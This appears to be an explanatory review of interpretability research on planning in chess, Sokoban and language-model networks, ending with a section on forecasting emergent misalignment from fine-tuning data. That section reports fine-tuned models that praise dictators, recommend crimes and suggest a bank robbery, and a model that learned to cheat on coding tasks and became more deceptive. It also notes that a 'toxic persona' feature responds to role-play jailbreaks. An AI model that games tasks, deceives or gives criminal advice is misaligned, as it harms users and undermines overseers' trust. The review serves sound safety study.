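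Jenner and colleagues next patched the network's 360 attention heads, the units that move information between squares. One head that stood out, L12H12 (the twelfth in layer 12), often seemed to carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links between squares, and they set the one carrying this information to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, which would turn 50% into 18%. Removing the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Finally, a probe on the trained network identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy.

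Another of their experiments tested a riskier prediction. Some heads follow the way a particular piece moves. If the third move is a rook move, the network should need its "rook heads" to compute what the rook will do from its new square. Blocking the information that the matching heads carried from this square reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the drop.

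Jenner and colleagues present their hypothesis as a guess based on the network's design, which is weaker than a dated prediction. The hypothesis was also less specific than the results, since it allowed for either the starting or the landing square to matter, and only the landing square proved important. The square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than they might have expected. They found the attention head L12H12 by searching, and its role is narrower than it appears from the averages. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, removing the head's special link had less effect than removing its other 4,095 links together.

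Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by this kind of pattern. The knight sacrifice is type 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. L12H12 mattered most for this type. For types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves (the player's own third and fourth). The fifth move's square mattered a good deal in type 11223 puzzles but hardly at all in type 11233. The seventh move seemed to be near the limit of what the network could do.

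Cruz proposed a rule that explains most of these differences. A future move has the largest effect when the two moves before it land on the same square, and the smallest when it lands where the opponent has just moved. The rule fits the third and fifth moves fairly well and the seventh less well. It also has exceptions, such as L12H12's behaviour in type 12334. Cruz derived the rule from the same experiments, so it is an accommodation until someone tests it on new puzzles.

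Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela's output was split between two first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This would be expected if the network compares continuations, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

A more serious complication came from puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of lookahead on these puzzles. Removing the L12H12 link had a similar effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

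Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The researchers chose the steering setting using other puzzles, which makes the result more convincing. But the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so some of the gain may have come from bolder play in general.

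The lookahead account had not predicted these mistakes. Someone who knew about L12H12 might have expected the network to play the winning move whenever the mechanism was working. The right move could also be found without internal methods. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

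Two other teams reproduced the main effects in chess, which is good independent confirmation, but both did their causal experiments on the same network. The controls for random damage are also strong, though they do less to rule out that the network has memorised common combinations.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what its actions would do. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This suggested planning, but extra time might also help a network that doesn't plan.

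Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that such an agent plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They then named two concepts that a planner might use for each square of the maze:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
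- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

The researchers chose these concepts because what happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on the neighbouring squares. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes for both concepts. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. The baseline was a probe that received the raw contents of the square. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored both kinds of probe by macro F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The probes on activations scored far higher. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input barely improved these probes but considerably improved the raw-observation probes, so the network had apparently already gathered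 the relevant information at each square.

This baseline shows that the answer was not obvious from the square itself, but it is a weak forecasting method to compare against, because anyone with a copy of the agent and the game could run both forward and see where the boxes went.

In the second step, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the maze. The arrows formed paths that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes switched to a different route when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted more accurately what it later did. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans consists mainly of selected examples, so this condition is the least well supported of the three.

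The third step was to alter the agent's plan. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent then had to complete the rest of the long route itself. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

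| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions redirected the agent in about three levels out of ten, so the evidence is the difference between the columns. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

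Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a separately trained DRC network builds such plans. They didn't need probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and 59 of them represent future paths. A high activation in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small sets of weights extend the path to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another route can replace it.

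When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. By changing the box channels, the researchers made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% they got with probes.

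The researchers also used their account to choose a change that nobody would probably have tried otherwise. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its paths faded on much larger ones. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40×40 level. This is a striking use of the mechanism, but the result is for a single level, and the researchers chose the multiplier. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

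The evidence is therefore most complete for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues derived their concepts from the game and tested them in three different ways, though they don't describe a preregistered forecast. Taufeeque and colleagues then confirmed the basic account at the level of individual weights. The two teams were not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso belonged to both. This work hasn't yet helped anyone outside research, but the result on the larger board shows that knowing a network's mechanism can help people extend its abilities.

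### What would show the planning reading to be wrong

The main alternative to planning is pattern recognition. An experienced chess player who has seen the combination many times may see the sacrifice on g6 and immediately think of the rook on h4, without working out that the combination gives checkmate. A network that did the same could represent h4, send the information to g6 and pass the probe test. Cruz acknowledges that the chess experiments can't show whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

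A better test would use pairs of unfamiliar positions in which the same combination looks equally attractive but a distant piece makes it fail in one of them. If Leela sacrificed the knight in both positions and represented the rook move just as strongly in each, the lookahead account would be wrong for those positions. Jenner's altered puzzles are similar, but the researchers kept only alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move, so the puzzles can't show how often Leela still plays a move that no longer works. Changing the rules of chess slightly, as Cruz suggests, would be another good test, because memorised combinations should then become much less useful.

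Researchers could also write a different third move into the activations. Most of the patching so far has made the correct move less likely, which shows that the network uses the information but not how. If the network looks ahead, the new third move should make it favour a particular first move that prepares for it, and researchers could predict that first move before the experiment. If the edit only made the network's choices worse, without favouring any particular move, that would count against lookahead.

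The forgotten puzzles make the claim harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any wrong move on the late layers' preference for safety. To prevent this, researchers would have to say in advance which positions should trigger that preference and check the middle layers as well as the final move.

In Sokoban, the evidence is weakest on whether the agent evaluates its plans. A test could use many pairs of levels with two routes of equal length, one of which leaves a box stuck against a wall several pushes later. An agent that evaluates its plans should drop the bad route from its decoded arrows before it starts pushing, and should do so more often when it has extra time. If the arrows led to the trap as often as to the target, and changed only once the box was nearly stuck, the agent would be following paths without predicting where they lead.

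## Do language models plan ahead, and did the finding hold up in other models?

A language model might write whole paragraphs without representing any later word in advance, because developers train it mainly to predict the next token and most text, unlike a board game, has no winning position to plan for. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning because the last word of a line has to fit a sound that appeared many words earlier. A model could write whatever makes sense and find a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

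### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used circuit tracing to work backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. An important group of these features was active on the line-break token between the two lines. The end of "grab it" had activated features for its sound, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line.

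They then tested the graph on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also activated a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". They tried the "green" intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, and it changed the final word only at the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model instead chose a word that led towards "habit".

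Finally, they activated either the "rabbit" or the "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a couplet about a bot named Claude, for example, it wrote the line "who tried to be helpful and green".

The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is the best evidence of planning. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so a representation of how the first line ended could not alone explain why the model chose one over the other. The features seem to represent particular words that the model might use, and changing them changed the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself.

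The 70% figure shows that the model can usually write towards a word a researcher has put in, but not that it usually picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say they chose to present successful cases. They tested different positions on only one poem.

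### What a refuted expectation is worth

The researchers hadn't expected to find planning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected two parallel paths that would meet at the end of the line, one favouring words that made sense and the other favouring words that rhymed.

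This makes the finding more credible in one respect, because researchers may keep trying analyses until they get the result they hope for, which here would have been improvisation. The researchers in this study also labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the interventions did. The planning hypothesis came from the graph, so the graph's fit with it can't count as a successful prediction, but the interventions tested the hypothesis and could have failed.

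A surprising result also needs more evidence than an expected one. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a successful risky prediction raised a starting probability of 0.2 to about 0.69. The same result would raise a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.9.

This was a failure of forecasting, since researchers with full access to the model and some of the best tools available guessed wrong about how it did a fairly simple task. The rhyme experiment does show that researchers can use their tools to correct their own mistakes. Olah's prediction about Othello-GPT is better evidence that they know something general about networks, because it went against the published result and turned out to be right.

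Other people had already proposed that language models might plan. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might contain information about later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In the "breadcrumbs" case, the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones. The experiments used a form of training that removes the incentive to prepare for later tokens. They suggested that small models such as GPT-2 do little pre-caching, but that it matters more in larger models. This suggested a year in advance that planning would grow with size, though it wasn't a forecast about rhymes.

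A future word that can be read from a model's activations isn't necessarily planned, because features that help predict the next token can also carry information about later ones. Such features are called breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes using a linear map to predict words up to several tokens ahead from Gemma 2's activations. The map relied more on features directly useful for the next token than on features that looked like preparation for later ones. How far ahead the encoded information reaches also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded information about tokens much further ahead.

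### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed a stricter definition of planning, which requires causal evidence that a model plans both forward and backward. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that prepare for it.

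In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model plans forward if it already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas" and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later. This probably isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Their main example does require both. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. If the noun were "banker", it should write "a". They tested five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes wrote "an" when they should have, and the 14-billion model did so more than 80% of the time.

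In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and they activated other features that promoted "an". Removing the planning features made the correct "an" less likely. On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features did not help. Removing or multiplying the planning features had little effect when the right answer was "a", which the models favoured anyway.

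Hanna and Ameisen tested whether strengthening "accountant" also strengthens "an" just because their vectors overlap. They froze all the other features while changing the planning ones, and most of the effect disappeared. That part of the effect had therefore depended on the intermediate "say an" features.

Hanna and Ameisen also use sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to compute the answer, 1, before it can choose "is" over "are". These sentences address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, because it is hard to regard "is 1" as a single word. Models smaller than 14 billion weights could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The planning in these sentences meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it extends only about one word ahead.

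The models showed much less planning in couplets. Each model wrote a second line for each of 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. It usually wrote most of the line without much use of the rhyme sound. Near the end, features that indicated the line was about to end caused the model to retrieve the sound from the first line.

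When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and tested whether the model completed these lines with the new rhyme more often than it did the original lines. With the intervention still in place, it reached the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the changes to the earlier words had not made the new rhyme noticeably more likely.

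The 14-billion model had a few features that seemed to be involved in planning short phrases. A feature for "night", for instance, could become active just before "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during children's stories, larger models were more likely to write a suitable phrase containing the word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated them.

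Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs different mechanisms for articles, verbs and rhymes. During ordinary training, the model also gets the correct "an" from the training text even if it would have written "a", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning might therefore encourage more planning, since the model continues from its own text, but they haven't tested this.

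### The same couplet in a smaller model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, which responded with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that pointed to a later word and whose suppression both removed that word and changed the text leading up to it. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where one group of features supplied the sound and another supplied the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". This circuit resembles the one Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Haiku.

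The same small model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduced the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule.

That result is suggestive, but their criteria are easier to meet than they look. Once the model has closed the bracket, the rest of the code will naturally be different and the "1" will be missing, so the test mainly shows that a feature associated with "1" affects the comma. They did exclude cases in which steering produced nonsense or the planned word already appeared in the prompt.

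### The rhyme word and the line break

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that others couldn't reproduce the Haiku result because the model and the transcoder were private. They used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the activations over 85 first lines, then steered the model at a single token using the difference between two of these averages.

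Steering at the last word of the first line could push every model towards the new rhyme, although the effect was weaker in a few models that rhymed poorly. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line set up its final word. They removed the first line and the final word, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model finish it. If the earlier words set up a rhyme with "brick", the model should produce a word such as "trick" more often than chance, even though "brick" was no longer in the prompt. All 23 models passed. In most, lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

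Maar and colleagues concluded that all language models with at least 1 billion weights plan ahead. They found similar effects with "a" and "an" in answers to questions.

However, the results from steering at the last word don't show that the model plans. Steering at "sick" towards words that rhyme with "pain" may have much the same effect as replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt, and the next line would then rhyme with "pain" whether the model chose the rhyme early or late. The test with the first line removed is better, but association could explain some of its result. A model trained on a lot of verse might fill the line after "fright" with darkness and dreams, and such a line will tend to end in "night" even if the model hadn't chosen that word in advance.

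The test also produced a more favourable result than Hanna and Ameisen's, partly because it measured something different. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small advantage from the line's wording. Maar and colleagues turned the steering off and removed the first line, so the model could use only the wording of the remaining line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished what a model stores at the line break from what it uses there. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The advantage of probes on the line break over probes on the next token grew with model size. This advantage was present at every size of Gemma 3, but was clear only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

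They then took pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activations from every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
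| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme word controlled the ending. Around layer 30, five attention heads moved the rhyme information to the line break, and patching that path alone changed 57% of the rhymes. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a steering experiment with much more data gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

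This is another case of a probe reading information that the model doesn't seem to use. A researcher who had only the probe results for Llama 3.1 70B might have reported that the model had a plan at the line break.

### An inert line break in four small models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the most direct attempt to repeat the Haiku experiment, reported in April that the effect at a single position had replicated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July showed why the exact position matters. The intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, but did nothing at the line break. Jacopin had also made an error in reading the transcoder, which made some rhyme features seem active when they weren't.

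A fuller study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), later tested four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders. In a typical prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth line, "And found a hidden passage", stopped before its last word. Activating a feature for "around" at the last token raised that word's probability from almost nothing to 0.48, but activating it at any of the line breaks had no effect.

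Jacopin compared 444 combinations of prompts and injected features. The effect was detectable in 247, and in all of those it was greatest at the last token. Random features also had their greatest effect there, though it was far smaller. So a sharp peak at one position isn't evidence of planning in itself, because it may just mark where an intervention has the shortest route to the output. Haiku's peak was interesting because it came several words earlier.

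These prompts left the model with almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin ran another experiment in which the prompts stopped at the line break and the model wrote the whole fourth line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines. In one set on Gemma 2 2B, the injected "around" became the *first* word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." The intervention affected the output, but the line still ended with the original rhyme.

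The planned scoring method could also have been misleading. Jacopin planned to count any line that ended in the injected rhyme, and by that measure successes in this set rose from 21 to 38. But some of those lines just repeated "around". After excluding lines in which "around" appeared before the last word, the count fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin reports both measures and acknowledges choosing the second after seeing the data.

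The earlier experiments depended on finding the right features, so the last one used none. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, then copied every activation at the line break from one to the other. Gemma 2 2B then ended 11 of 1,260 lines with the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. The difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed slightly between the poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme, but the model didn't use it to choose the ending.

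Jacopin set the criteria for the main experiments before running them, which makes the negative result more convincing. The result still applies only to small models, and the patching was done on only one of them. Jacopin describes the plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains part of the conflict. Small models have less spare capacity, Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger ones, and Jacopin's models are probably far smaller than Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. But size can't explain all of it, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there has almost no effect in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Differences in architecture or training must matter too, but nobody has identified which ones.

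The transcoders also differ. Anthropic's had 30 million features, and the largest that Jacopin used had about 2.5 million. Jacopin's intervention multiplied the probability of the target word by nearly ten million with some public transcoders and by less than twenty with others. A weak result may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model. In a joint post from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that small models seemed to predict rhymes for "bent" with a mixture of features for endings such as "-nt" and "-en". They couldn't tell whether the models worked this way or the transcoders had split one feature into several.

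The most important difference between the two steering experiments is probably how the features were found. Anthropic traced the causes of the word "rabbit" backwards, which can lead to features that act early. Jacopin lacked the tools to do this with the public transcoders and instead searched for features whose output pointed directly at a rhyming word. Such features tend to make the model say the word immediately, which would explain all the lines that began with "around".

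However, that explanation isn't enough to defend the claim that Gemma 2 2B forms a plan at the line break, because quite different methods agree that it doesn't, at least in this model. Nainani and colleagues worked backwards from the rhyme and found improvisation. Jacopin's patching experiment didn't need features. Maar and colleagues' steering vectors, which also needed no transcoder, had pronounced effects at the line break only in larger models.

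For Claude, the supporting evidence still comes from Anthropic. It includes the J-space swaps that changed a planned rhyme and a result from May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into written explanations. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the explanations mention "rabbit" as a planned rhyme before Claude Opus 4.6 writes it. This adds some support because it uses a different tool on a newer model. But such explanations show only what someone can read from the activations, and the rabbit couplet had been public since March 2025, so the newer model may have seen it in training.

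The original finding is therefore credible for Haiku, but it doesn't hold for language models in general. Gemma 3 27B is the best independent match, but the evidence there is weaker than it first appears. Ma and Rui's patches changed the sound that the model had to rhyme with, so the line break might hold only a copy of that sound, which the model uses when it reaches the end of the next line. Nobody has shown that the line break holds a particular word, as Haiku's seems to hold "rabbit".

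### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would keep the rhyme sound fixed and change only the word the model is likely to choose. Two first lines could both end in "fright", one about a ghost and the other about a boxer. The model might normally end the ghost poem with "night" and the boxing poem with "fight". Researchers would copy the activations at the line break from the boxing poem into the ghost poem. If those activations encode a chosen word, the ghost poem should end in "fight" more often, and the words leading up to it should make "fight" a likely ending even for another copy of the model that hasn't seen the first line. If they encode only a sound, "night" should remain the most common ending.

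The patch might also carry over the subject of boxing, so they would need to compare it with a patch from another boxing poem that usually ends in a different "-ight" word. If the ghost poem became more about boxing but its last word did not depend on which boxing poem they used, that would be evidence against a planned word.

Gemma 3 12B and 27B would be good models to start with, because they belong to the same family and gave opposite results at the line break. On the 27B model, researchers should also compare features traced back from the rhyme with features chosen for their direct output. If only the first kind worked at the line break, Jacopin's negative steering results would be weak evidence about planning. Only Anthropic can run the same patching experiment on Haiku. If patching did not change Haiku's choice between "rabbit" and "habit", the original interventions probably created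 the plan they seemed to reveal.

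## Can a model's internals forecast what fine-tuning will do?

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a particular skill or manner. They can't always foresee the result. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that results from training on one narrow flaw.

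Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the reported rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions Betley's team selected and 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the change.

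Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

A reliable forecast of this effect would pass both tests of interpretability. It would be a risky prediction, because a file of bad car advice contains nothing about banks, and it would be useful, because a developer could reject the data before creating a harmful model.

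### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, proposed using persona vectors to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or dishonesty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract one from a plain description of the trait. The program writes instructions for the model to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite, then asks the model the same questions under both. After discarding unsuitable answers, it subtracts the average activations without the trait from the average with it, as researchers do for steering, and scales the result, *v*, to length one.

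Fine-tuning should strengthen a trait if the dataset's answers show more of it than the model's own answers would. For each of *n* questions *x*ᵢ, let *y*ᵢ be the dataset's answer and *m*ᵢ the answer the model gives before training. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the model's average activation as it processes answer *y* to question *x*. The dataset's score is

(1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)·*v* − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)·*v*]

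Suppose a dataset has answers to three medical questions, and their projections on the "evil" direction are 3.1, 2.4 and 3.5, for a mean of 3.0. The model's own answers to the same questions project at 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, for a mean of 1.0. The dataset's score is the difference between the means, 2.0, which is a warning that fine-tuning on it may make the model more "evil". Another dataset consists of speeches for villains in plays, and its answers also average 3.0, but the model's own speeches for the same villains average 2.9. This dataset scores only 0.1 because it mostly teaches the model to do what it already does.

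*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Runjin Chen's team found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much the model then showed the trait. This is evidence that the vectors measure character, but it isn't a forecast, because the shift is measured after training.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the vectors on data that no one had trained on yet. They had a model write wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels, from mildly wrong (such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Madrid) to extremely wrong (such as having it float in the Gulf of Mexico). They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on each level. With the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the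 most extreme. The data's projections on dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people) had also risen with each level, so a developer could have used the vectors to tell roughly which datasets were worst.

A simpler measure that uses only the model's outputs could also forecast misalignment. The researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the wrong answers. The lower this probability was, the more misaligned the model became after training, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject.

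The vectors did worse on a harder test. The researchers trained the model to assert 12 false facts, using two datasets for each. For one, the model had written the answers under an instruction to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, the instruction had described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on all eight persona vectors. (Here the comparison was with a matched set of true answers instead of the model's own.)

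Language models that judged the text did no better. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. The persona vectors did at least detect the falsehoods in the datasets. The amount of misalignment depended more on how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training, as measured by a probe. That is a clue to the mechanism, but the measurement requires a trained model, and by then a developer can test the model's behavior directly.

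### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with misaligned models and looked for what had changed. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

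The strongest was feature 10, which they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

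Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters during its original training, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but such a character also behaves badly on other subjects. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the surprising result and chose the feature for its effect on misalignment, so results that played no part in that choice are better evidence.

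When models were trained on a mixture of good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of it was bad. The behaviour test first showed misalignment at 25% bad data for health answers and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

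The feature seems to give an early warning only in the sense that it was more sensitive to small amounts of bad data than the researchers' 44-question test. They measured it after fine-tuning on each mixture, so they didn't show that it rises earlier in a training run, or that anyone could have used it to predict the outcome from the original model. A larger behaviour test might also have detected a problem when 5% of the data was bad.

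The researchers also tested the explanation by retraining a model that insecure code had made misaligned. If fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a character the model already knew, a little good data should restore its usual character. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. These results fit the persona explanation, but they do little to rule out others, because any shallow change to the model might be just as easy to reverse.

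Other researchers have confirmed the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features caused misalignment rates of up to 62%, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished model. This matters because a direction can help forecast the effects of fine-tuning only if it exists beforehand.

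### Removing a direction during training

If a direction explains why a narrow lesson spreads, removing it during training should stop the spread. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. Researchers identify the direction for an unwanted concept and ablate it throughout fine-tuning so that training can't use it. Ideally, the model still learns the narrow lesson but doesn't apply it elsewhere.

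In a closely related experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions.

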